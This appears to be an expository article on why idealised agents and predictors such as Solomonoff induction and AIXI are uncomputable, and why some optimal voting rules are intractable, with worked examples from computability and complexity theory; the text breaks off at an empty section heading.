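# Computational intractability of ideal agents and of optimal preference aggregation

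## The three ideals and the basic terms of computability and complexity

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In one tradition within it, researchers define a mathematical ideal, such as a perfect predictor, a perfect decision-maker or a perfectly fair vote, prove theorems about it, and only then ask how an actual machine might come close. Several of the best-known ideals cannot be run on any computer, either because no program for them can exist or because every known program would take far too long. Two branches of theoretical computer science make these claims precise: computability theory, which covers what programs can do with unlimited time and memory, and complexity theory, which covers what they can do with a reasonable amount.

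### Three ideals

The most ambitious ideal is a universal predictor. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method, Solomonoff induction, that starts with every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and reweights them all as data come in. If a computable process generates the data, the method's probabilities converge on the correct ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it makes few more errors than a predictor given the process from the start. Marcus Hutter later turned the predictor into an agent, AIXI, which looks ahead over all possible sequences of actions and responses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Alignment researchers care about AIXI because it is one of the few precise descriptions of an agent far more capable than people, and proving anything about an agent requires a precise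 description. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit where Hutter directs research, wants methods "provable enough to support real safety claims" and plans to apply the strongest of them to agents built on language models. Its longer-term aims include "deconfusion around intelligence, corrigibility, and alignment", where corrigibility means, roughly, that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

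A more modest ideal is the planner that acts optimally under Bayesian uncertainty. It knows the rules by which its world changes but sees the current state only through imperfect observations. It assigns a probability to each possible state, updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule after every observation, and follows the plan with the best expected result. For example, a doctor who planned this way would order a test before choosing a treatment exactly when the expected improvement in treatment outweighed the test's drawbacks. In alignment, an AI assistant that does not know what its user wants faces a similar problem, with the user's wishes as the hidden state. Whether it should ask, act or accept a correction depends on the value of what it would learn.

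The third ideal is a rule that combines many people's rankings into the best single winner or ranking by some stated standard. Majority voting alone is not enough, as *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) shows with three characters from *Alice in Wonderland* who vote on whom to behead. The Queen ranks the Hatter first, then the March Hare, then the Dormouse. The Duchess ranks the March Hare first, then the Dormouse, then the Hatter. Alice ranks the Dormouse first, then the Hatter, then the March Hare. The Hatter beats the March Hare, the March Hare beats the Dormouse, and the Dormouse beats the Hatter, each by two votes to one. So there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority comparison, and a good rule has to find the outcome that comes closest to satisfying the voters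 in some other sense. Developers who train an AI model on many people's judgements face the same problem, because the training procedure has to settle disagreements somehow. Theorems about voting rules are a natural place to look for a fair way to do this. But Faliszewski and colleagues, crediting John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick, point out that a rule with wonderful mathematical properties has no practical use if nobody can work out who won.

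### What no program can compute

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each of infinitely many possible inputs, such as "is this number prime?". An algorithm is a finite list of mechanical steps for answering it. In the 1930s several mathematicians proposed exact definitions of "mechanical". The most familiar uses Alan Turing's imaginary machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, these definitions are equivalent, so we can discuss what "a program" can do without naming a computer. A decision problem is computable, or decidable, if some program always halts with the right answer.

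The classic problem that fails this test is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Answering this can take deep mathematics. It is easy to write a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one, but for more than three centuries no mathematician could tell whether such a program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it would not.

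Turing showed that no single program settles all such cases. Suppose a program H always correctly reports whether a given program halts on a given input. We can use H to build a program G that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If H reports "halts", G goes into an endless loop; if H reports "runs forever", G stops. Suppose we run G on its own text. If G stops, then H must have reported that it runs forever, and H was wrong. If G runs forever, then H must have reported that it halts, and H was wrong again. The argument works against every candidate for H, regardless of speed or memory, so no correct H exists. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers.

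Half of the halting problem is still easy, because if a program halts, running it long enough will show that it does. Computability theorists call a problem like this semicomputable, meaning that a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Similarly, a number is semicomputable from below if a program can produce increasing lower bounds that approach it, even if no one can tell how much further they will rise.

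The next level up is limit computability, where a program's successive guesses converge to the right answer, though no one can tell when they are close. The halting problem is limit computable. A program can first guess "runs forever", then run the program in question and change the guess to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and the last guess is always right, but this procedure never confirms that a guess of "runs forever" is final.

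Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable function as one with an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be at least limit computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". This minimum seems sensible, but it is low because the preliminary answers may take arbitrarily long to settle. Limit computability alone therefore doesn't guarantee the quality of the answer a user gets by stopping the algorithm at a given time.

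There are infinitely many levels above this one. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is a number such that" and "for all numbers", where a program can check whatever follows these phrases. Σ means that "there is" comes first, Π means that "for all" comes first, and a subscript counts the blocks of consecutive phrases of the same kind. Δ marks problems that can be defined with either phrase first.

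| Level | Form of the definition | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | both Σ₁ and Π₁ | Is n prime? | answer |
| Σ₁ | there is | Does program p ever halt? | confirm "yes" |
| Π₁ | for all | Does p run forever? | confirm "no" |
| Δ₂ | both Σ₂ and Π₂ | Does p halt while q runs forever? | converge to the answer |
| Σ₂ | there is, for all | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? | not even converge, in general |
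| Π₂ | for all, there is | Does p halt on every input? | not even converge, in general |

For example, "p halts on every input" means that for every input there is a number of steps after which p has stopped. A program can check whether p has stopped after a given number of steps, so the definition needs only two phrases, "for every" and "there is", and the problem is at Π₂. "p halts on only finitely many inputs" means that there is a bound such that, for all inputs above the bound and all numbers of steps, p has not yet stopped. This definition also needs two phrases but starts with "there is", so the problem is at Σ₂.

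The limit-computable problems are exactly those at Δ₂, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* presents as the Limit Lemma. The hierarchy has no highest level. A halting oracle is an imaginary component that instantly answers any halting question about ordinary programs. A machine with this oracle still could not solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle, because the diagonal argument applies to them too.

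### What takes too long

Many computable problems are infeasible to solve in practice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts Alan Cobham's 1965 argument that a function's difficulty, like its uncomputability, is intrinsic to the function and doesn't depend on the program used to compute it. Complexity theorists measure this difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the input length n, taking the worst case for each length. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is manageable only for small n.

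| n | n³ | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

The cubic program finishes the last row in a thousandth of a second. On a computer a thousand times as fast, the cubic program can handle inputs ten times as long in the same running time, while the exponential program can only go from inputs of length 50 to inputs of length 60. Faster hardware therefore helps only a little with an intractable problem, and it does not help at all with the halting problem.

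P is the class of decision problems that some program solves in polynomial time. An example is whether two whole numbers share a divisor greater than 1. Euclid's method of repeated division answers this with at most about five divisions per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. A program that instead tries every smaller number as a possible divisor does about twice as much work for each additional binary digit. For a number with sixty binary digits, it can require more trials than there have been seconds since the universe began. Researchers usually treat P as the class of problems that can feasibly be solved. This is only a rough fit, because a program that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time, but problems that arise naturally in P tend to have small exponents.

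NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of large numbers add up to exactly a given target. A selection that reaches the target is a certificate, because a program can check it by adding the numbers up. Finding such a selection can be much harder. A list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, and although there are faster methods than trying them all, the known ones still take exponential time in the worst case. The definition doesn't require a short certificate for a "no", and it is hard to see what short proof could show that none of the selections works.

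Problems can be compared using a reduction, a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. If A reduces to B, a fast program for B gives a fast program for A, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, let A be the problem of deciding whether a set of logical clauses can all be true at once, where each clause is true if at least one of its three conditions holds, and each condition sets a variable to true or false. Let B be the problem of deciding whether a host can invite k guests, no two of whom dislike each other. The translation sets k to the number of clauses and creates three possible guests for each clause, one per condition, who all dislike one another. Every guest who stands for "x is true" also dislikes every guest who stands for "x is false". Any k guests who can be invited together must then include exactly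 one from each clause, with no contradictions among their conditions, so making those conditions true satisfies every clause. Conversely, if the clauses can all be satisfied, the host can invite one guest from each clause whose condition holds. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved the NP-completeness of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a propositional formula makes the formula true. Their proof encodes the run of an arbitrary certificate-checking machine as a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the machine accepts some certificate. To show that another problem in NP was NP-complete, it was then enough to reduce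 satisfiability to it, and Richard Karp soon had a list of 21 NP-complete problems. A polynomial-time program for any one of them would yield polynomial-time programs for everything in NP, so none exists unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Some voting problems appear to be harder still. Θ₂ᵖ (read "theta-two-p") is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can also query an NP oracle, a hypothetical component that answers any NP question in one step. The program must submit all its questions before it receives any answers. The standard example is the voting rule proposed by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. In the beheading vote, the Hatter needs only one swap. If Alice moves him above the Dormouse, he beats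 both rivals by two to one. Whether k swaps are enough for a given candidate is an NP question, since the swaps are the certificate. But to win, the candidate must also have no rival who needs fewer swaps, and there is no obvious certificate for that. A program with the oracle can ask about every candidate and every plausible number of swaps at once, then compare the scores. Faliszewski and colleagues sketch the proof that Dodgson's winner problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, so every other problem in the class reduces to it.

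PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all the classes above, because a program can try possibilities one after another and reuse the same memory each time. Typical PSPACE problems involve games, such as deciding whether Black has a winning strategy from a given position on an n × n Go board, where whoever has more stones after n² rounds wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this problem as PSPACE-complete. Black has a winning strategy if Black has a move such that, for every reply, Black has a further move, and so on until Black wins at the end of the game. Writing out such a strategy in full can take exponentially many lines. Planning under uncertainty has a similar structure, with chance in place of the opponent, because the planner acts, observes something, and must then choose a next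 action that fits the observation.

Uncomputable and intractable problems also differ in whether an approximation can come with a guarantee of accuracy. For some intractable problems, a fast program can find an answer that is guaranteed to be within a known distance of the best one. The number-selection problem above is one of these, since getting within a fixed number of digits of the target is easy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. No program can provide such a guarantee in general for a quantity that is only limit computable, because a program that could always certify its own accuracy would make the quantity computable. Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncomputable, while the hard voting rules are computable but intractable. Bayesian planning can be either. Leike and Hutter cite results showing that planning under partial observation is undecidable when there is no limit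 on how far ahead the planner must look, and PSPACE-complete in a standard version with a fixed horizon.

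## Why Solomonoff induction cannot be computed

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits so far. The sequence can encode text, images or weather records. No single computable method can match its eventual success on all the sequences that programs can generate.

### The universal prior

The method needs a reference machine U, a universal computer that can imitate any other when its input starts with the right instructions. U reads its program one bit at a time, prints its output one bit at a time and cannot erase anything it has printed. Suppose that a fair coin decides each bit of the program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output then begins with the string x. Any particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so:

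M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The program p includes only the bits that U has read by the time it finishes printing x, so no program counts twice. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to M(x), and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth. Strings that short programs can print therefore get higher probability.

Given data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(1 | x) = M(x1)/M(x). This is the share of the total weight of programs whose output starts with x that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. For example, after a thousand 0s, "print 0 forever" and "print a thousand 0s, then 1s" both fit the data. If the second program is 12 bits longer in U's language, it has 1/4096 of the first one's weight.

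Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. They add to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than 1. This makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure.

### What the prior achieves

Suppose that a computable process, which may be random, generates the data. Let μ(x) be the probability that its output begins with x, and let K be the length of the shortest instructions that make U imitate it. The coin tosses spell out those instructions with probability 2^(−K), and U then prints x with probability μ(x). So for every x:

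M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance, and the method's guarantees follow from it. The simplest case is a process with no randomness, where μ(x) stays at 1 along the true sequence. M makes an error when it assigns the wrong next bit at least as much probability as the right one. The right bit then has probability at most 1/2, so M's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that probability from falling below 2^(−K), so M can make at most K errors. For a sequence that a 100-bit program generates, that means at most 100 errors, however long the sequence is.

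If the process is random, even a predictor who knows it will make errors. Let E be the expected number of errors of this informed predictor, who always guesses the likelier bit. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, proves that the universal predictor's expected number of errors is at most E + 2H + 2√(EH), where H is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. Since this limit on H does not depend on the length of the sequence, researchers shorten the bound to E + O(√E), where O(√E) stands for a term that grows no faster than a constant times √E. For a process with K = 100, the bound works out as follows:

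| Informed predictor's errors | Most additional errors to expect | Additional errors as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | – |
| 10,000 | 1,804 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,790 | 1.7% |

So the excess stays below a fixed number when the informed predictor makes only finitely many errors. Otherwise it can keep growing, but it becomes negligible relative to E as E grows. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also gives cases in which no other predictor could have a significantly better bound.

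These error bounds assume realizability, that is, that the true process is among the hypotheses, which here means it is computable. An approximate match is also enough, because Hutter shows that if some hypothesis stays within a total divergence c of the true process (divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), the limit on H rises only by c.

Another guarantee holds whatever the source of the data. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of log₂(1/q) when it gave probability q to the bit that came next, so the penalty is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty and 1 for an even guess. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives from dominance that, on every sequence, a universal mixture's total penalty exceeds any competitor's by at most a constant. For M and a computable predictor, that constant is the number of bits required to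 make U imitate the predictor.

### The adversary argument

Anyone who has a predictor's program can construct a sequence that defeats it. Take Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). An adversary always writes the bit to which the rule assigns the lower probability, and writes 0 if there is a tie. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the adversary writes 0. The estimate falls to 1/3, so the adversary writes 1. This returns the estimate to 1/2, and the adversary writes 0 again. The result is 010101…, a simple pattern on which the rule never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

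The same method works against every computable predictor Q:

1. Compute Q's probability that the next bit is 1 to within 1/6. A program can do this because Q is computable.
2. If the computed value is at least 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. The computed value is off by less than 1/6, so Q's true probability for the bit just written is less than 2/3.
4. Repeat forever. If Q guesses at random using its own probabilities, it makes at least N/3 errors on average over the first N bits.
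5. Steps 1 to 4 are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable. A predictor that runs this program makes no errors at all.

The margin of 1/6 comes from *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026). Without some margin, the adversary could get stuck, because no program can always determine whether a number it can only approximate is exactly 1/2.

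It follows that no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. M does, so M cannot be computable. If M were computable, an adversary could use it as Q, and M's probability for the resulting sequence would shrink towards zero at least as fast as (2/3)^N. But the sequence would be computable, so by dominance that probability could never fall below some fixed 2^(−K).

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 used a version of it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam required a universal method to detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself, and showed that no method could meet both requirements. Solomonoff induction detects every computable pattern but is not computable.

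*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a sequence that defeats a predictor need be only slightly more complex than the predictor, since the program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few additional lines. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, as Laplace's rule does. For a predictor whose program takes billions of bits, the theorem guarantees failure only on some sequence whose description may be about as long as that program.

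Computable predictors can still be universal for a smaller class. Leshem constructs one that does almost as well as every primitive-recursive predictor. Roughly, these are the predictors whose programs fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Leshem's predictor gradually adds them from a list and gives more weight to those with fewer errors so far. After N bits, it has made at most on the order of √N more errors than any given predictor on the list. The adversary argument shows that this combined predictor cannot be primitive recursive. The method does not extend to all computable predictors because it needs a list of programs that always give an answer, and no program can produce a complete list of these without including some that fail to answer. The predictor is also far from practical, since primitive-recursive programs can take astronomically long to run.

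### Approximating the prior from below

An algorithm can still compute lower bounds on M(x) that rise towards the true value. At stage k, it runs every program p of up to k bits for k steps and adds up 2^(−|p|) for those that have printed x. Later stages can only add to this total, so M is semicomputable from below.

Prediction is harder because it needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising numbers can move either way. Suppose that only four programs could matter. Program A has 3 bits, B has 2, C has 1 and D has 3. The first three print x at very different speeds and then immediately print another bit:

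| Steps | What happens | Bound on M(x) | Bound on M(x1) | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A prints x, then 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | B prints x, then 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | C prints x, then 0 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 0.29 |

The prediction would be 1 after a thousand steps and 0 after a million. The estimate changes so late because C, the shortest program, is also the slowest. Short programs can run for an extremely long time before they print anything, and this does not reduce their weight in M.

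D is still running. The correct answer is 0.375 if D eventually prints x and then 1, is 0.25 if it prints x and then 0, and stays at about 0.29 if it never prints anything. Someone might be able to work out what D does in this small example, but a universal machine has infinitely many programs like D, and the halting problem rules out a general method for deciding which of them will ever print anything.

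No computable rule can determine how many steps are enough for even a modest accuracy, such as 1/6. If one existed, a program could run the approximation for that many steps and use the result in step 1 of the adversary argument. The adversary would then produce a computable sequence on which M never gave the correct next bit a probability of 2/3 or more. This is impossible, because M's probability for the correct bit must approach 1 on every computable sequence. Hutter describes the achievable precision as "arbitrary but not pre-specifiable".

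Sterkenburg concludes that M's approximability is little help to anyone who has to predict by a deadline. If a computable rule decides when to stop approximating, the resulting predictor is computable and so no longer universal, but without such a rule nobody can carry out the procedure mechanically. This seems right about universality, though a predictor that isn't universal may still be very good on the data people care about. A designer can penalise slow programs as well as long ones, as the speed prior does, but this replaces M with a different ideal.

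### How the definition changes the level of uncomputability

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places four versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy. Each version's level is the level of the problem of deciding whether a probability it assigns is greater than a given fraction.

| Version | Probability of a string | Conditional probability, used for prediction |
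|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁, semicomputable from below | Δ₂, limit computable |
| M, normalised | Δ₂, limit computable | Δ₂, limit computable |
| Infinite outputs only | Π₂, not limit computable | Δ₃, not limit computable |
| Infinite outputs only, normalised | Δ₃, not limit computable | Δ₃, not limit computable |

The conditional version of M is limit computable because the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both converge and M(x) is never zero. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that it is not semicomputable. If a program could produce rising lower bounds that converge to the probability of a 1, another program could write 1s until the lower bound for the next bit exceeds 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s would end, because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable, and M's probability of another 1 would eventually exceed 1/2. The resulting sequence would be computable and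 contain infinitely many 0s, but M would assign a probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before each of them. This contradicts M's success on computable sequences.

The other versions exist because M is only a semimeasure. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a Bayesian has reason to object, since someone whose beliefs violate the probability axioms will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. One repair is to normalise M by rescaling the probabilities of the next bit to add up to 1. According to Leike and Hutter, the normalised prior predicts as well as M and is still limit computable.

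The other repair removes the cause of the problem by counting only programs that go on printing forever. To count towards M(x), a program only has to print x at some time, which is a Σ₁ condition. Under this repair, it must also print at least n bits for every n, which is a Π₂ condition like "p halts on every input".

Leike and Hutter turn this observation into a proof by building a universal machine that encodes questions of this form. For each n, the machine has a program that prints a marker string and then, for example, runs the nth ordinary program on one input after another, printing a 0 each time it halts. The output is infinite exactly when the nth program halts on every input, and an infinite output raises the marker's probability by 2^(−n−2). The machine's other programs give equal probability to the marker and to the same string with 0s and 1s swapped, so comparing the two probabilities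 answers the question. A program that converged to these probabilities would also converge to the answer to every such question, which is impossible. Because the proof uses a specially built machine, it does not show that the infinite-output version is this hard on every universal machine.

### Dependence on the reference machine

All the guarantees above contain K, and K depends on the choice of U. If U needs c bits of instructions to simulate another universal machine V, then adding those c bits to any program for V makes it a program for U. U's prior is therefore at least 2^(−c) times V's prior for every string, a relation that Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call the key to the strong convergence results. The standard reply to worries about the choice of machine is that c doesn't grow with the data, so the choice matters less and less as data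 accumulate. Neth explains that the predictions of any two normalised universal priors almost surely converge, meaning that both priors assign probability zero to the exceptions.

However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. We can build a new machine from an ordinary universal machine. If the first bit of the input is 0, the new machine prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. The new machine is also universal, and it needs only one additional bit to imitate the old one. But if the ordinary machine gives ten 0s a probability of 1/8, the new one gives a probability of at least 8/9 that the next bit after ten 0s is a 1. Neth calls machines with this kind of bias "gruesome".

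Here the bias causes only one error, because an eleventh 0 rules out the favoured program and the two machines agree from then on. But a designer could add enough rules of this kind to make the predictor wrong a million times in a row on a sequence of 0s. The error bound would still hold, since "print 0 forever" would now take at least a million bits on the new machine. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the bounds arbitrarily large. Any real dataset is finite, so a bound with an unlimited constant guarantees nothing about it until someone specifies the machine.

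*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine, an obvious common choice. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, and the theory would account for their translators and background information separately. This would keep the hidden constants small and make different people's results comparable, but it would not show that the agreed machine suits the world being predicted. Sterkenburg makes the related objection that universality justifies all universal machines equally, so any argument for one of them must rest on something else and looks like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

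Averaging over universal machines doesn't remove the choice of machine either. Young studies a predictor that spreads its initial belief over all universal machines and updates that belief on whole datasets. He proves that any such average is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

Neth argues that the standard replies to the two problems, uncomputability and dependence on the machine, undermine each other. The first reply is to use a computable approximation, and the second is that different priors converge. But every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, namely the one an adversary would construct against it. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed to converge. More data may even drive them towards maximal disagreement. Requiring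 all approximations to rule out the same sequences would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. Calling a predictor an approximation of Solomonoff induction is therefore no evidence that it works well, unless the claim comes with a specific machine and limit and a separate argument that these suit the data.

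## AIXI and its computable versions

Solomonoff induction only predicts, and its predictions don't affect the data it receives. AIXI also chooses actions, which partly determine the data it learns from. This makes AIXI harder to compute and more sensitive to the choice of prior.

### The definition

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives each one a positive weight w(ν), with more weight for simpler environments. The weighted average is the universal mixture ξ:

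ξ(percepts | actions) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions) over all environments ν

After history h, with m steps left, AIXI takes the action a₁ that maximises

Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (r₁ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | h, a₁…aₘ)

Here a₂ is the action after next, e₂ is the percept that follows it, and r₂ is the reward in that percept. Σ(e₁) sums over every possible e₁, and max(a₂) takes the maximum over every possible a₂. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, weighting each possible percept by its probability under the mixture and assuming that it will again choose the best action after each percept. If there is no last step, m goes to infinity and a discount gives later rewards less and less weight.

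AIXI explores because its formula alternates between averaging and maximising. Suppose an agent has two steps left and a choice of two slot machines at each step. The old machine always pays 0.5. The new one has a 0.4 probability of being a machine that pays 1 every time, and otherwise it never pays. If the agent had to fix both choices in advance, its best plan would be to play the old machine twice, for a total of 1. But the formula lets it choose again after seeing the first result. If it starts with the new machine, it can stay there after a 1 and return to the old machine after a 0, for an expected total of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. AIXI therefore tries the new machine without a separate rule for exploring.

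The search is expensive. With four actions and ten possible percepts, looking 20 steps ahead involves about 10³² branches, even before anyone computes ξ.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of machine intelligence, uses the same average, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

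AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine, and Leike and Hutter prove this with another adversary. If a program computed AIXI's choices, a computable environment could run that program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, but a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has deviated. AIXI would learn that its current behaviour brings no reward, so the value it expects would fall towards zero. But this environment has some fixed weight w in the mixture, which does not fall because the environment is consistent with every percept so far. Deviating is therefore worth at least w, so AIXI would at some point have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

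### Ties and endings

Leike and Hutter identify two reasons why AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable.

One obstacle to computing an optimal policy is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Suppose a program produces better and better estimates of both values. If the values differ, the program eventually settles on the better action. If they are equal, the estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the program may switch between the actions forever, even though either would do. A rule such as "go left unless right is strictly better" does not help, because the program cannot determine whether right is strictly better or only looks better for now. Leike and Hutter prove that for some environments, the optimal policy with such a rule is not limit computable.

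An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action that is nearly as good as the best. For example, it can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than a small margin. Once the estimates move by much less than the margin, the choice stops changing. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent loses very little value.

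The other reason is that some environments end. Like the universal prior M, the mixture ξ gives weight to programs that stop producing output, and an agent in such an environment eventually receives no more percepts. Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite future adds up the rewards in histories that last until step m, then lets m grow without limit, so only histories that last forever count. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 followed by rewards of 0 forever. Under this definition the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second.

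This definition also makes the value harder to compute. To show that a value exceeds some number, a program would have to check that for every step there is a later step at which the expected reward in surviving histories is still high enough. This is a Π₂ question, like whether a given program halts on every input.

Leike and Hutter fix this with a recursive value function, which counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not anything follows. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can never lower the total, so a program can approximate it from below. The agent now takes the reward of 1, and its values are limit computable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI for a broader class of utility functions, which assign values to histories that end as well as to infinite ones, so the designer can decide what an ending is worth. An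 optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference.

The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for each kind of agent.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, infinite future, original value | Δ₄ | Δ₃, and not limit computable on some reference machines |
| AIXI, infinite future, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂, limit computable |
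| AIXI, fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂, limit computable |
| Agent that knows its environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁, computable |

The last row applies to computable environments that never end. Discounting makes rewards after some step negligible, so the agent can stop its search there. AIXI's uncomputability therefore comes from its mixture over all environments, not from looking ahead.

The limit-computable agent still has no deadline by which its choices are reliable. For some reference machines, Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that gives a great deal of weight to an environment with two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 at every later step. The second gives a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose correctly, so it has to determine whether the program halts. A limit-computable agent can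 start by preferring the first action and switch if the program halts. But if it has to act by a fixed time, it may choose the first action even though the program halts later.

Convergence also applies only to one fixed history. Once an agent acts on a preliminary answer, it has a new history, possibly a worse one, and the approximation starts again.

### The effect of a bad prior

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that this can be a very weak guarantee.

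A bad universal prior can keep an agent from ever acting. For example, a prior could give 1% of its weight to an ordinary universal mixture and 99% to a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as long as the agent does nothing, but predicts rewards of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. This prior is still a universal mixture, since every environment keeps some positive weight. If doing nothing has a value of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent does nothing, because doing anything else has a value of at most 0.01. It never discovers that the hypothesis is false, because both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts for an agent that does nothing.

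An agent with a bad prior, unlike a predictor, may never see the data that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter prove that for any AIXI agent there is another universal mixture under which that agent scores almost 0 on the Legg–Hutter measure while the best agents score almost 1. There is also a universal mixture under which the policy "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that bad priors also refute a conjecture that AIXI almost surely converges to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. More exploration can help, for example through Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Some randomness seems necessary, since *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem that no deterministic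 policy is sure to end up within ε of optimal in every computable environment if ε is less than 1/4.

This kind of eventual optimality is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the history the agent has reached. An agent that has permanently destroyed its only source of reward therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could now do better.

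### Computable versions

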